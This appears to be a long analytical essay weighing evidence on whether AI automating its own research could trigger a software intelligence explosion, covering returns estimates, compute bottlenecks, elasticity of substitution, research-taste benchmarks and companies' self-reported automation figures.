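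The larger of the two depends on how many extra copies of an AI would be as useful as a smarter version, which is hard to estimate. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a model with twice the effective compute. Forethought looked for the number of doublings in the AI workforce that would help research as much as this better model. It estimated about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity, and settled on 2. Giving capability some extra weight is reasonable, since Ho and Whitfill themselves see the focus on the number of copies as a flaw. But there is little evidence for choosing 2, and choosing 1 instead would cut Forethought's median to 0.6.

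A reader could also combine the two approaches. Ho's tenfold rate of progress gives an r of 0.67 on fixed chips. That rate already includes improvements made after the main training run, so the only upward adjustment left to apply from Forethought is its doubling for capability, which brings r to about 1.3. Forethought's 30 percent reduction for worsening returns then lowers r to just over 0.9. With such rough inputs, this is too close to 1 to count as evidence for either side.

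To turn its estimates into probabilities, Forethought simulates the loop many times with different inputs. In these simulations, r is as likely to fall between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. It has about a 58 percent chance of exceeding 1, which is why Forethought thinks progress will probably accelerate, at least at first. The simulations also vary the initial speed-up in software progress (from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold), the distance to the limits of software and the benefit of adding researchers in parallel.

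In about 60 percent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years do. These are years of total progress at recent rates. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so three years of total progress means six years of software progress.

The 60 percent is the probability of three years of progress, not the probability that r exceeds 1, although the two figures are similar. A large enough initial speed-up can deliver three years of progress even if the loop is already fading. Every simulation also starts with AI that can do all of AI research, and assumes that nobody pauses to check the results or the legal risks. Erdil's 10 percent accounts for the chance that such AI does not arrive in time, so it is not directly comparable to the 60 percent.

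Forethought says it does not put much faith in the specific numbers. It also points out that weaker AI systems may find many of the easy improvements before full automation, leaving fewer to find afterwards. A version of the model that includes this gradual build-up gave broadly the same results.

### Acceleration without a runaway

When r stays above 1, the growth model predicts infinite efficiency. Nobody seems to expect that, but Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that even the approach to infinity is harder to achieve than such models suggest. This is partly because the usual equation leaves out the possibility that growth keeps accelerating without becoming infinite by any particular date. A grows this way if, for example, it increases at a rate proportional to A × log(A).

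The paper's main argument is that AI research happens in rounds. An AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can contribute. The paper calls the time this takes the "generation time". If the first round takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if no round can be shorter than a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so growth can't become infinite by any fixed date, however large the gains from each round.

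Even if each round is shorter than the last, the total time can still grow without limit, as it does when rounds last a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on. For the total to stay finite, the rounds have to shrink faster than that, and according to the paper, developers are very unlikely to be able to bring them arbitrarily close to zero. The paper suggests that progress would accelerate while automation was shortening the rounds, then continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and eventually level off.

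This gives skeptics limited support, because a software intelligence explosion requires a period of accelerating progress, and the paper's own scenario includes one. If the shortest possible round were a month and each round doubled efficiency, software would still become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year. Forethought's 2025 model already includes a limit on software, and its headline results barely change in a version where developers must retrain each generation from scratch. According to the 2026 paper, making AI research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, even without further acceleration.

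The paper also implies that measuring r over a few doublings can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, because whether growth runs away depends on returns over the whole course of the process. Such measurements are still some evidence, but high returns now could be followed by much lower ones, or the reverse. Even if monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and kept rising in the same steps, it would never become infinite at a fixed date. Most central estimates of r are also close to the threshold, where small errors make a large difference to the forecast.

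### Whether experiments could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and historical data, so they want experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much this changes the number of useful innovations they find. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A third would measure how much software progress comes from better data. But testing an idea at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one of them, which few organizations can afford.

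*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, raises a different objection, that AI agents can do research on their own and still have steeply diminishing returns, as long as humans contribute something the agents can't. It draws on work by Tom Cunningham, who compares the agents to workers picking the apples they can reach. The agents quickly collect the easy improvements and then get stuck, and it becomes worth paying humans again to reach higher branches. A better model reaches more apples, and then the same thing happens.

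The examples in the post fit this description. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 percent faster. In a public contest to train a similar model the fastest, a training method invented by humans cut the time by 21 percent, while two improvements credited to AI systems cut it by about 1 percent each. Newer models may well do better, which Cunningham's account also predicts.

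The post concludes that experiments in the next year or two will reveal little, because AI will still be unable to do all of the research itself. Agents could have poor returns now and still produce an explosion once they no longer needed humans. If that is right, disappointing results from agents are weak evidence for the skeptics, but proponents are relying on a change in behavior that nobody can observe beforehand. The post still supports preparing the experiments now, so that laboratories can run them cheaply when AI is close to full automation.

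The objection has less force against the experiment with compute budgets, which does not need AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill's cut from 0.96 to 0.32 depends on compute contributing about two-thirds of research input, which they inferred from one company's spending in one year. The experiment could measure that contribution directly, though it might change after AI took over the research.

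## Compute and experiments as the limiting input

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* corrects for a fixed supply of chips, but assumes that the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is exactly 1. The correction therefore weakens the feedback loop without limiting how fast progress could become. The skeptics' central argument is that the elasticity is below 1, which would cap the speed of progress no matter how many researchers a company ran or how clever they were.

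Erdil and Barnett make this argument in their Epoch AI essay. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Software progress takes experiments as well as thought. Nobody can work out from first principles which changes to a training method will help, so researchers have to train models and look at the results.
2. Thought can't replace experiments beyond a certain point. Good researchers waste fewer training runs, but once they waste almost none, adding more researchers does little.
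3. Experimental compute can't grow quickly without factories. AI could help people make chips faster, but only if it were at work throughout the semiconductor industry, and probably in the industries that supply it.
4. A software-driven acceleration therefore stops early, and progress has to wait for more chips.

The dispute is about the second premise, since hardly anyone disputes the third and most proponents accept some version of the first. Erdil and Barnett point out that programming libraries, AI coding tools and labor-saving laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research, with only marginal effects on the pace of science. But as they acknowledge, this is evidence that research tasks depend on one another. It provides little direct evidence about whether thinking can substitute for experiments.

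### What an elasticity of 0.7 would mean

Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity production function. With K for experimental compute and L for research labor, both equal to 1 at today's level, research input is

F = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and w is the weight on compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. If K stays at 1, F then cannot exceed w^(1/ρ).

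Erdil and Barnett borrow an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated it in 2014 for labor and capital in US manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.43. If compute and labor have equal weights, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5. With Ho and Whitfill's compute weight of 0.67, it is about 2.5, so a company with infinitely many perfect researchers would do research only about two and a half times as fast as it does now.

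The table gives the value of F for larger and larger workforces on fixed chips.

| Research labor multiplied by | σ = 0.7, compute weight 0.67 | σ = 0.7, equal weights | σ = 0.83, equal weights | σ = 1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 5.0 | 32 | No ceiling |

With Forethought's value of 0.6 for λ, which allows for duplicated work, the two ceilings at σ = 0.7 fall to about 1.8 and 2.6.

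Erdil and Barnett say that an elasticity of 0.7 would make a software-only singularity fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They don't show the calculation, but the growth model gives roughly this result. An improvement in efficiency speeds up the loop only if the product of r and the percentage by which F rises when labor rises 1 percent is above 1. With equal weights, that percentage starts at 0.5, so r has to be above 2. Once the AI workforce has grown tenfold, the percentage is 0.27, so r has to be above 3.7. With a compute weight of 0.67, the thresholds for r are 3 and 6.4.

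These thresholds apply to r before any correction for fixed chips. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.96 is far below all of them. The figure of 2.0 that comes from Ho's faster rate of software progress matches the lowest threshold and is below the rest. Forethought's estimate before its cuts for fixed hardware was 4, just above 3.7. So if 0.7 is right, Erdil and Barnett's claim holds for nearly any published estimate of r. In practice the workforce would probably grow a hundredfold or more as soon as AI took over the research, using up most of the available gain at once. The company would get a two- to fourfold speed-up, but too little feedback would remain to increase it further.

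### Whether manufacturing is a good guide

Erdil and Barnett offer 0.7 only as an example, and they know of no good estimate for AI research. Tom Davidson criticizes the analogy in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough. He reports that economists' estimates of this elasticity outside AI research run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, these imply a ceiling of anywhere from about 2 to about 100, depending on the industry.

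One of his objections is that economists typically estimate the elasticity in places where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change that ratio by several factors of ten. Nobody has tested the formula over such a wide range. This is a good reason to distrust the exact ceiling, though it doesn't show whether the true one is higher or lower.

He also notes that manufacturing data show the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers about a laboratory whose staff were all as good as its median employee. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone were as good as its best employee. If that is even roughly right, the elasticity can't be 0.7, because excellent human researchers would already exceed the maximum speedup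 that value allows for infinitely many superhuman ones. But these are eight guesses about a hypothetical laboratory, and the best employees may seem so productive partly because they get more compute than their colleagues.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because many new workers have to share the existing machines in the short run, but given time, people invent new ways of working that make better use of them. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. That seems optimistic. If finding a way to do AI research with less compute requires training runs, thinking faster won't shorten the process by much.

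Davidson puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, based on how fast he thinks progress could go with unlimited superhuman researchers and today's chips. He finds a limit below ten times today's speed implausible, and one below thirty times somewhat implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, such as redesigning experiments or stopping bad ones early. He converts these speeds into elasticities by giving compute and labor equal weights. If compute instead has a weight of 0.67, an elasticity of 0.83 limits progress to only 7 times today's speed, and a limit of 30 times requires an elasticity of about 0.89.

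The weight on compute therefore matters almost as much as the elasticity, and Ho and Whitfill's figure for it comes from one company's spending. Asking researchers how much losing compute would slow them could give a different figure. Suppose a team with a tenth of its compute would, after adapting, work about 2.5 times more slowly. If the elasticity is close to 1, that implies a weight of 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5. Ho and Whitfill's r on fixed chips would then double from 0.32 to 0.64, and the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 would rise to 8.5. Neither change is enough to produce an explosion on its own, but both weaken the case against one.

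### Two answers from one set of data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on AI companies. They collected headcount, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are complements, a company should spend a smaller share of its budget on compute as the price falls, because extra chips are of little use without more people. With an elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would halve spending on compute relative to staff. If they are substitutes, the company should buy so much more compute that its share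 of the budget rises. Compute's share did rise, and their first estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, far above 1.

Their second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so it uses the price of a near-frontier experiment instead of the price of chips. Frontier training runs have grown so quickly that this price has risen faster than wages, even though each unit of computation costs less. Companies have nonetheless devoted a growing share of spending to experiments, as they would if extra researchers couldn't replace experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

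The two specifications lead to opposite interpretations of the same rise in compute spending. Which one is right depends on whether the scarce input is computation, which has become cheap, or large experiments, which have become expensive.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for an estimate of how companies respond to the cost of those experiments. The near-perfect statistical fit of the second version is not reassuring either, because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

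The first version also has weaknesses. When Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onward, the estimate drops from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.65. When they calculate compute prices differently, it drops to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the difference between 2.58 and 0.89 matters a lot to the case for a software explosion.

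Whitfill and Wu's theory is more useful than their estimates. If the elasticity is above 1, growth runs away without limit as long as r is above 1. If it is exactly 1, only the researchers' share of r counts toward that threshold. If it is below 1, runaway growth requires improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu think that is fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI. These conditions only describe what happens eventually, though. With an elasticity of 0.95, the ceiling is so high that software would probably reach its physical limits first.

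The skeptics' argument is therefore strongest when it is about large experiments, because the version about raw compute fits poorly with how AI companies have spent their money.

### Innovations that only pay off at scale

Erdil also has an argument about scale, separate from the one about complementarity. He thinks most important innovations take experimental compute to discover and are useless in small models, so progress would slow down once training runs stopped growing, even if companies had plenty of compute for experiments. Josephson, in the Epoch AI newsletter guest post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones a key crux of the debate.

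In his Epoch AI post on software progress, Ho gives examples of innovations whose value depends on scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Training with human feedback and training models to reason would probably have done little for GPT-2, although researchers could have had either idea at that stage.

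The main quantitative evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which contains the comparison between Transformers and older networks that Ho relies on. By an earlier estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues investigated which innovations caused this drop.

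They first removed well-known improvements from a small Transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most improvements individually reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the gains partly overlap. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, still left the total below a hundredfold.

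They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, these trends imply a 352-fold gain from switching to the Transformer. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, contributes another factor of 3.7. The scale-independent changes they count contribute only 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,400-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. By contrast, an earlier paper by Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), attributed only about a fifth of nine years' gains to the Transformer.

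This supports half of Erdil's claim, since a few innovations did become much more valuable as models grew. But the Transformer was already useful at small scale. It beat the LSTM about eightfold in models that would fit on a phone, so a team of AI researchers restricted to tiny experiments would have noticed it.

It is less clear whether they would have recognized its full importance, and the two big innovations provide conflicting evidence. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage with models of at most 29 million parameters, which suggests that a series of small-scale tests can reveal an idea that scales well. Chinchilla scaling supports Erdil's argument better. The rule it replaced was wrong partly because it came from experiments on models that were too small. The two rules give similar results within the range of those experiments and diverge only in larger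 models.

This study's reliance on extrapolation somewhat weakens it as evidence for a bottleneck. The 352-fold figure comes from extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. If such extrapolations are reliable, AI researchers could also use them to find scale-dependent ideas using little compute, and if they aren't, the evidence that most progress depended on scale is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues warn that modest changes in the slope of the LSTM's trend could alter the multipliers.

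Software on a fixed stock of chips could also progress faster than it did in the smallest models studied, where a hundredfold gain over eleven years works out to about 1.5-fold a year, compared with the threefold usually quoted. A company in the middle of a software explosion would have a fixed stock of chips, but a very large one. If its AI researchers found an architecture that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, the company could get the large-scale gain immediately. It would lose only the part of measured progress that comes from applying existing ideas to ever larger training runs.

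A large part of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency may have come from building larger models. When Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of growing models with an LSTM, efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year. The same models show no progress when compared with a plain Transformer, because their one innovation doubles efficiency at every size.

The study stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data or current post-training methods. Ho points out that capabilities kept improving in the year before his post even though training compute grew little. Better data would explain that more easily than innovations that depend on scale, and nobody has shown that gains from data require increasingly large training runs.

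### Choosing experiments better

Proponents answer that progress depends on how much researchers learn from their chips. Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a number for this, the benefit of extrapolating from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. They hold the number constant, so it doesn't affect whether an explosion happens. But in several of his replies, Davidson in effect argues that AI researchers would keep raising it.

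*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this ability directly. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt was allowed 40 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. To separate judgment from programming skill, they had the model under test choose the experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system, the same in every attempt, wrote the code. They also paid 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

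Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, needing 2.3 times less computation than the experts to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.4), at about a thirtieth of their cost. Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

In the production function, an ability like this increases the effective amount of K, which the skeptics' argument holds fixed. A company whose AI researchers kept doubling this ability would have no ceiling. As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, which raises its probability that improving research judgment alone can sustain a singularity from 51 to 88 percent. They call this substitution naive, which is fair because it assumes that results from eight small problems apply to frontier research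 and that the trend continues.

In the same study, Jaffe and Sherburn got a less dramatic result when they compared the final scores that models reached with the whole budget. Relative to the experts' scores, these have doubled about every fifteen months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Both results can be true because scores tend to flatten out. If an expert gains almost nothing in the last twenty hours, a model that is only slightly ahead after twenty hours is counted as needing half the computation. AI has quickly come to need less computation to match human results, but its ability to exceed them has improved at the old pace, and an explosion would need a great deal of that ability.

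The problems also gave researchers quick, clear feedback and needed only a single chip. The study included no ideas that have to be tried at scale, which are the ones skeptics worry about most. The budget also leaves out the compute the models use for thinking, which would compete with experiments for the same chips in an explosion. The study is still the best evidence so far that judgment can replace some experimental compute, but the reduction it shows is about a factor of two.

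*Identical Runs, Different Results* (September 2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, offers a smaller piece of evidence that computation still matters when the researcher stays the same. Runs by the same agent and model tended to score higher when they used more of their computing budget, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs. The extra computation may not have caused the higher scores, since an agent may keep going when its search is going well.

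### Cheaper experiments and the historical record

Better software lets the same chips run more experiments on models of a given capability. Davidson argues in the Forethought note that both inputs would therefore grow during an explosion, and he thinks this completely undermines the skeptics' argument.

Better algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same compute if experiments on models of a given capability remain useful. But the company would also use those algorithms to train stronger frontier models. If research requires experiments that are, say, a hundredth the size of the biggest training run, a more efficient algorithm improves both the experiments and the training run, and the number of experiments the company can run stays the same. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their second model.

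Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from experiments that use a shrinking fraction of the company's chips, though this again depends on whether results from small experiments extrapolate to larger ones. He also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet measured progress has stayed fast.

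This is a serious problem for anyone who takes Whitfill and Wu's estimate of roughly zero literally, because it implies that adding researchers without adding large experiments should have achieved almost nothing. The skeptics' best defense comes from Gundlach and colleagues. If most of the measured gains came from using a couple of older ideas in larger models, the rate of new discoveries could have fallen without showing up in the efficiency figures. The historical record would then be weak evidence on whether a shortage of large experiments slows discovery. But this defense is only as reliable as their extrapolation, and it makes training runs the bottleneck instead of experiments.

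The version of the argument that uses raw computation fits the historical record less well. The computation used in AI training runs has grown about ten-million-fold in roughly a decade, far more than any company's research staff. With an elasticity of 0.7, labor should have become the scarce input long ago and laboratories should have had little use for more chips, but they are still buying them as fast as they can.

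### Routes that need few chips

Davidson also replies that researchers have several ways to improve AI, and only one of them has to escape the bottleneck. They might write better programs around existing models, or have models produce data to train their successors. In a production function with a low elasticity of substitution, the scarcest input limits output. Davidson thinks AI research is different because a company can use whichever method is not held back.

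He is right that a single average elasticity can hide a route with weak bottlenecks. But an intelligence explosion also requires a route that allows large gains. Improvements to the programs around a model might need hardly any compute and still run out after a tenfold gain. A company that moved from one limited route to the next would have a series of speed-ups instead of a self-reinforcing loop. Using models to generate and check data also requires compute.

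Davidson also mentions an extreme case, which he tentatively credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. An unlimited number of automated researchers could replace computers altogether by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Thought can therefore in principle substitute fully for experiments, so a formula with a hard ceiling must be wrong in the limit. This makes no practical difference when the supply of chips is fixed, as Davidson more or less concedes, because the automated researchers run on chips themselves and would do the arithmetic much less efficiently than those chips could do it directly.

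Every chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments, which is a problem for proponents that most models leave out. In the production function, the ceiling is proportional to K, so a company that gave half its experimental chips to AI researchers would halve the ceiling. It could avoid this by using chips that serve paying customers instead, but the supply of those chips is limited. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a recent economic model of the loop, explicitly sets experimental bottlenecks aside and leaves the division of chips between these uses to later research.

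### How far apart the two sides are

Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but could well do so after a few factors of ten. He says elasticities between 0.83 and 1 give similar results until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above suggests the results differ earlier, since at a thousand times today's labor, research runs 10 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times as fast with an elasticity of 1.

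Davidson now thinks the value of exactly 1 in Forethought's main model is probably a little too high. A ceiling in the simulations would presumably lower Forethought's 60 percent probability estimate for three years of progress in one year.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure AI capabilities on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the self-improvement loop would sustain itself if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. It has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but a shortage of compute for experiments could push it back down. They list how laboratories divide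 their research spending between people, data and different uses of compute as one of the biggest unknowns. Whitfill and Wu, who are also co-authors of this paper, had to guess at that division in their own work a year earlier.

Although Davidson criticizes the skeptics, he gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite the bottlenecks. Ho's estimate of about 15 percent, for software progress of the same size, falls within that range. Davidson says it is hard to know whether he and Epoch disagree.

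## Whether AI can take over the researcher's job before most other jobs

The estimates of r and the ceilings on research speed apply once AI does the research. For a software explosion to come soon, AI also has to take over that research early, while most other work still needs people. According to Erdil, proponents expect AI to become superhuman at coding and research well before it becomes superhuman at remote work in general. They reason that because AI is already fairly good at coding and reasoning, the loop needs only a little more progress to start.

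The order in which AI takes over jobs affects what kind of explosion is possible. If AI takes over research at about the same time as other desk jobs, companies will also have AI at work in chip design and in the industries that supply chip factories, so the stock of chips would probably not stay fixed for long. Progress might still accelerate enormously, but not because of better software alone.

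In their essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs, in many industries, before it can fully replace researchers. Accordingly, Erdil wrote in his own essay in April 2025 that he did not expect algorithmic progress to speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. There is now a year and a half of evidence to compare with that prediction.

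### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

Erdil and Barnett support their claim with O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 US occupations down into tasks. They took the 14 tasks listed for medical scientists and asked which an AI could do by abstract reasoning alone, meaning linguistic, logical or mathematical work such as coding or writing reports.

They judged that six of the 14 qualified, including writing journal articles, applying for grants and advising physicians. The other eight include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, and planning and directing studies. The six average 73 on O\*NET's importance score, and the other eight average 82. Only one of the five most important tasks qualified.

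They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use but no physical presence, and those that need physical presence. They concluded that much of research consists of physical work and managing long, complicated projects, and that AI able to do all of this could already do many jobs that are more routine.

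The obvious weakness is that medical science differs from AI research, which is done on computer clusters and involves no tissue samples. Without the physical tasks, the argument has to rest on the middle group and on skills like coordinating with colleagues and keeping a project on course for months. AI research does need those skills, but the medical scientist's task list is little evidence of how much.

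The physical tasks can even count against the conclusion. Erdil and Barnett include retail workers among their examples of people with more common jobs, and they usually have to be in the shop. If the need for physical presence delays automation, AI research should be automated before retail work. Erdil's solo essay avoids this problem because it compares AI research only with other remote work.

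The labels are also guesses. Erdil and Barnett classify planning and directing a study as requiring more than abstract reasoning, and teaching laboratory procedures to technicians as requiring only abstract reasoning, but a reader could reasonably reverse both labels.

### Moravec's paradox

Erdil's second argument is about how good AI would be at the researcher's job once it could do it. It starts from Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that human brains didn't evolve to do long multiplication efficiently, so machines easily beat them at it, whereas brains have evolved over a very long time to see, move and cope with changing situations.

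Erdil applies this to speed. He says computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at searching the web and compiling a report, as OpenAI's Deep Research does. AI's speed advantage is likely to be smallest on the tasks it learns last. Reasoning models fit this pattern, since they generate a lot of text for every sentence of the answer.

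A small part of a job that AI can't speed up can greatly limit how much faster the whole job gets done. If AI does 90 percent of a researcher's work a thousand times faster and the remaining 10 percent at human speed, the whole job goes only about ten times faster, because the slow tenth takes up almost all the time. Forethought's example of 30 AI systems per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, assumes that no such remainder exists.

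Erdil also thinks AI will at first need at least as much computation to do a person's remote work as a human brain uses, which he estimates at 10^15 operations per second. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data center chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21 operations per second, enough to match about four million brains, a tiny fraction of the world's remote workers. This shortfall is one of his main reasons for expecting full automation of remote work to take decades.

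But four million is far more than the number of people doing frontier AI research. On Erdil's assumptions, a company with only a hundredth of those chips could run 40,000 artificial researchers if it used the chips for nothing else. A shortage of computation is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do everyone's job, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI companies will use what they have on their own research first.

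Measurements of cost on actual AI research are mixed. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, AI had a thirtyfold cost advantage over human experts, which is larger than Erdil's argument would suggest. An earlier comparison by METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each one percent gain in speed. It then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve an already highly optimized version. According to The Decoder, agents had made only small contributions. The models in that comparison were older, and the easy improvements had already been made.

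### The tasks of AI research itself

O\*NET describes tasks too broadly to settle whether AI can take over the AI researcher's job before most other jobs. Its closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of the 15 tasks listed for that occupation, analyzing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe almost anything an AI researcher does.

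In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore propose their own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle at a frontier company. The category for running things, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service for customers stable. They split a task when they thought AI would probably master two parts of it at very different times.

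Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. At 2, AI assists and a human leads. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, AI leads, completing most of a task from a general request while a human supervises and corrects. AI works with little or no human involvement only at 5.

The ratings are subjective, as Denain, Kwon and Ho say, and a total score would be hard to interpret. Nobody knows which of the sixty tasks an explosion requires. AI systems might not need to write each other memos summarizing their results, and they might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research. But the list does show which research tasks coding benchmarks don't measure.

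Ho had tried something similar on his own job in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). He chose three tasks, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI agents to attempt each, and forecast when they would succeed on the first try, with a result good enough for him to use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
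| Write a publishable article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but Ho would rather have started again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes made up | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho guessed that the first task would take a person familiar with the model several days. The third takes him about two hours, most of it tedious, but he expected AI to need longer to master it than the first. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people can be hard for AI. He cites a finding that the tasks AI can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter when the work involves looking at a screen and clicking, though their length was growing about as fast as for other tasks.

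Ho expects to keep his job when AI can do all three, and to spend his time on whatever it still does badly. If AI writes better podcast questions than he and his colleagues do, for instance, the hard part becomes asking a good follow-up during the conversation. He thinks this can go on for surprisingly long, because people often don't know about a bottleneck until they hit it. For the same reason, he thinks forecasts of the form "this job is just doing Y" predict automation too early.

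The same reasoning applies to AI research, but less strongly. Ho writes about AI for the public, and much of what slowed the agents down was style, layout and unfamiliar websites. A company trying to automate its own research can rebuild its tools so that AI doesn't have to click on anything.

### What the companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence that AI research is being automated early comes from the companies that do it. The best-known claim is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which said in June 2026 that Claude, the company's AI, was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into its products and systems. *RSI Is the New AGI* puts the share at less than 5 percent before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code. In September, Anthropic said Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Leading research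 here corresponds roughly to level 4 of Epoch's scale. The 80 and 26 percent figures are self-reported, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind the 26 percent figure.

Neither measures how much faster research goes. Anthropic's developers were each producing about eight times as much code as before coding agents, but according to The Decoder, the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR (2026) estimates the gain in a July note. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas production function, eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, they become between 2.3 and 2.7 times as productive. The gain would be lower still if AI writes longer programs for the same purpose,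 and higher if AI also helps with the rest of the job.

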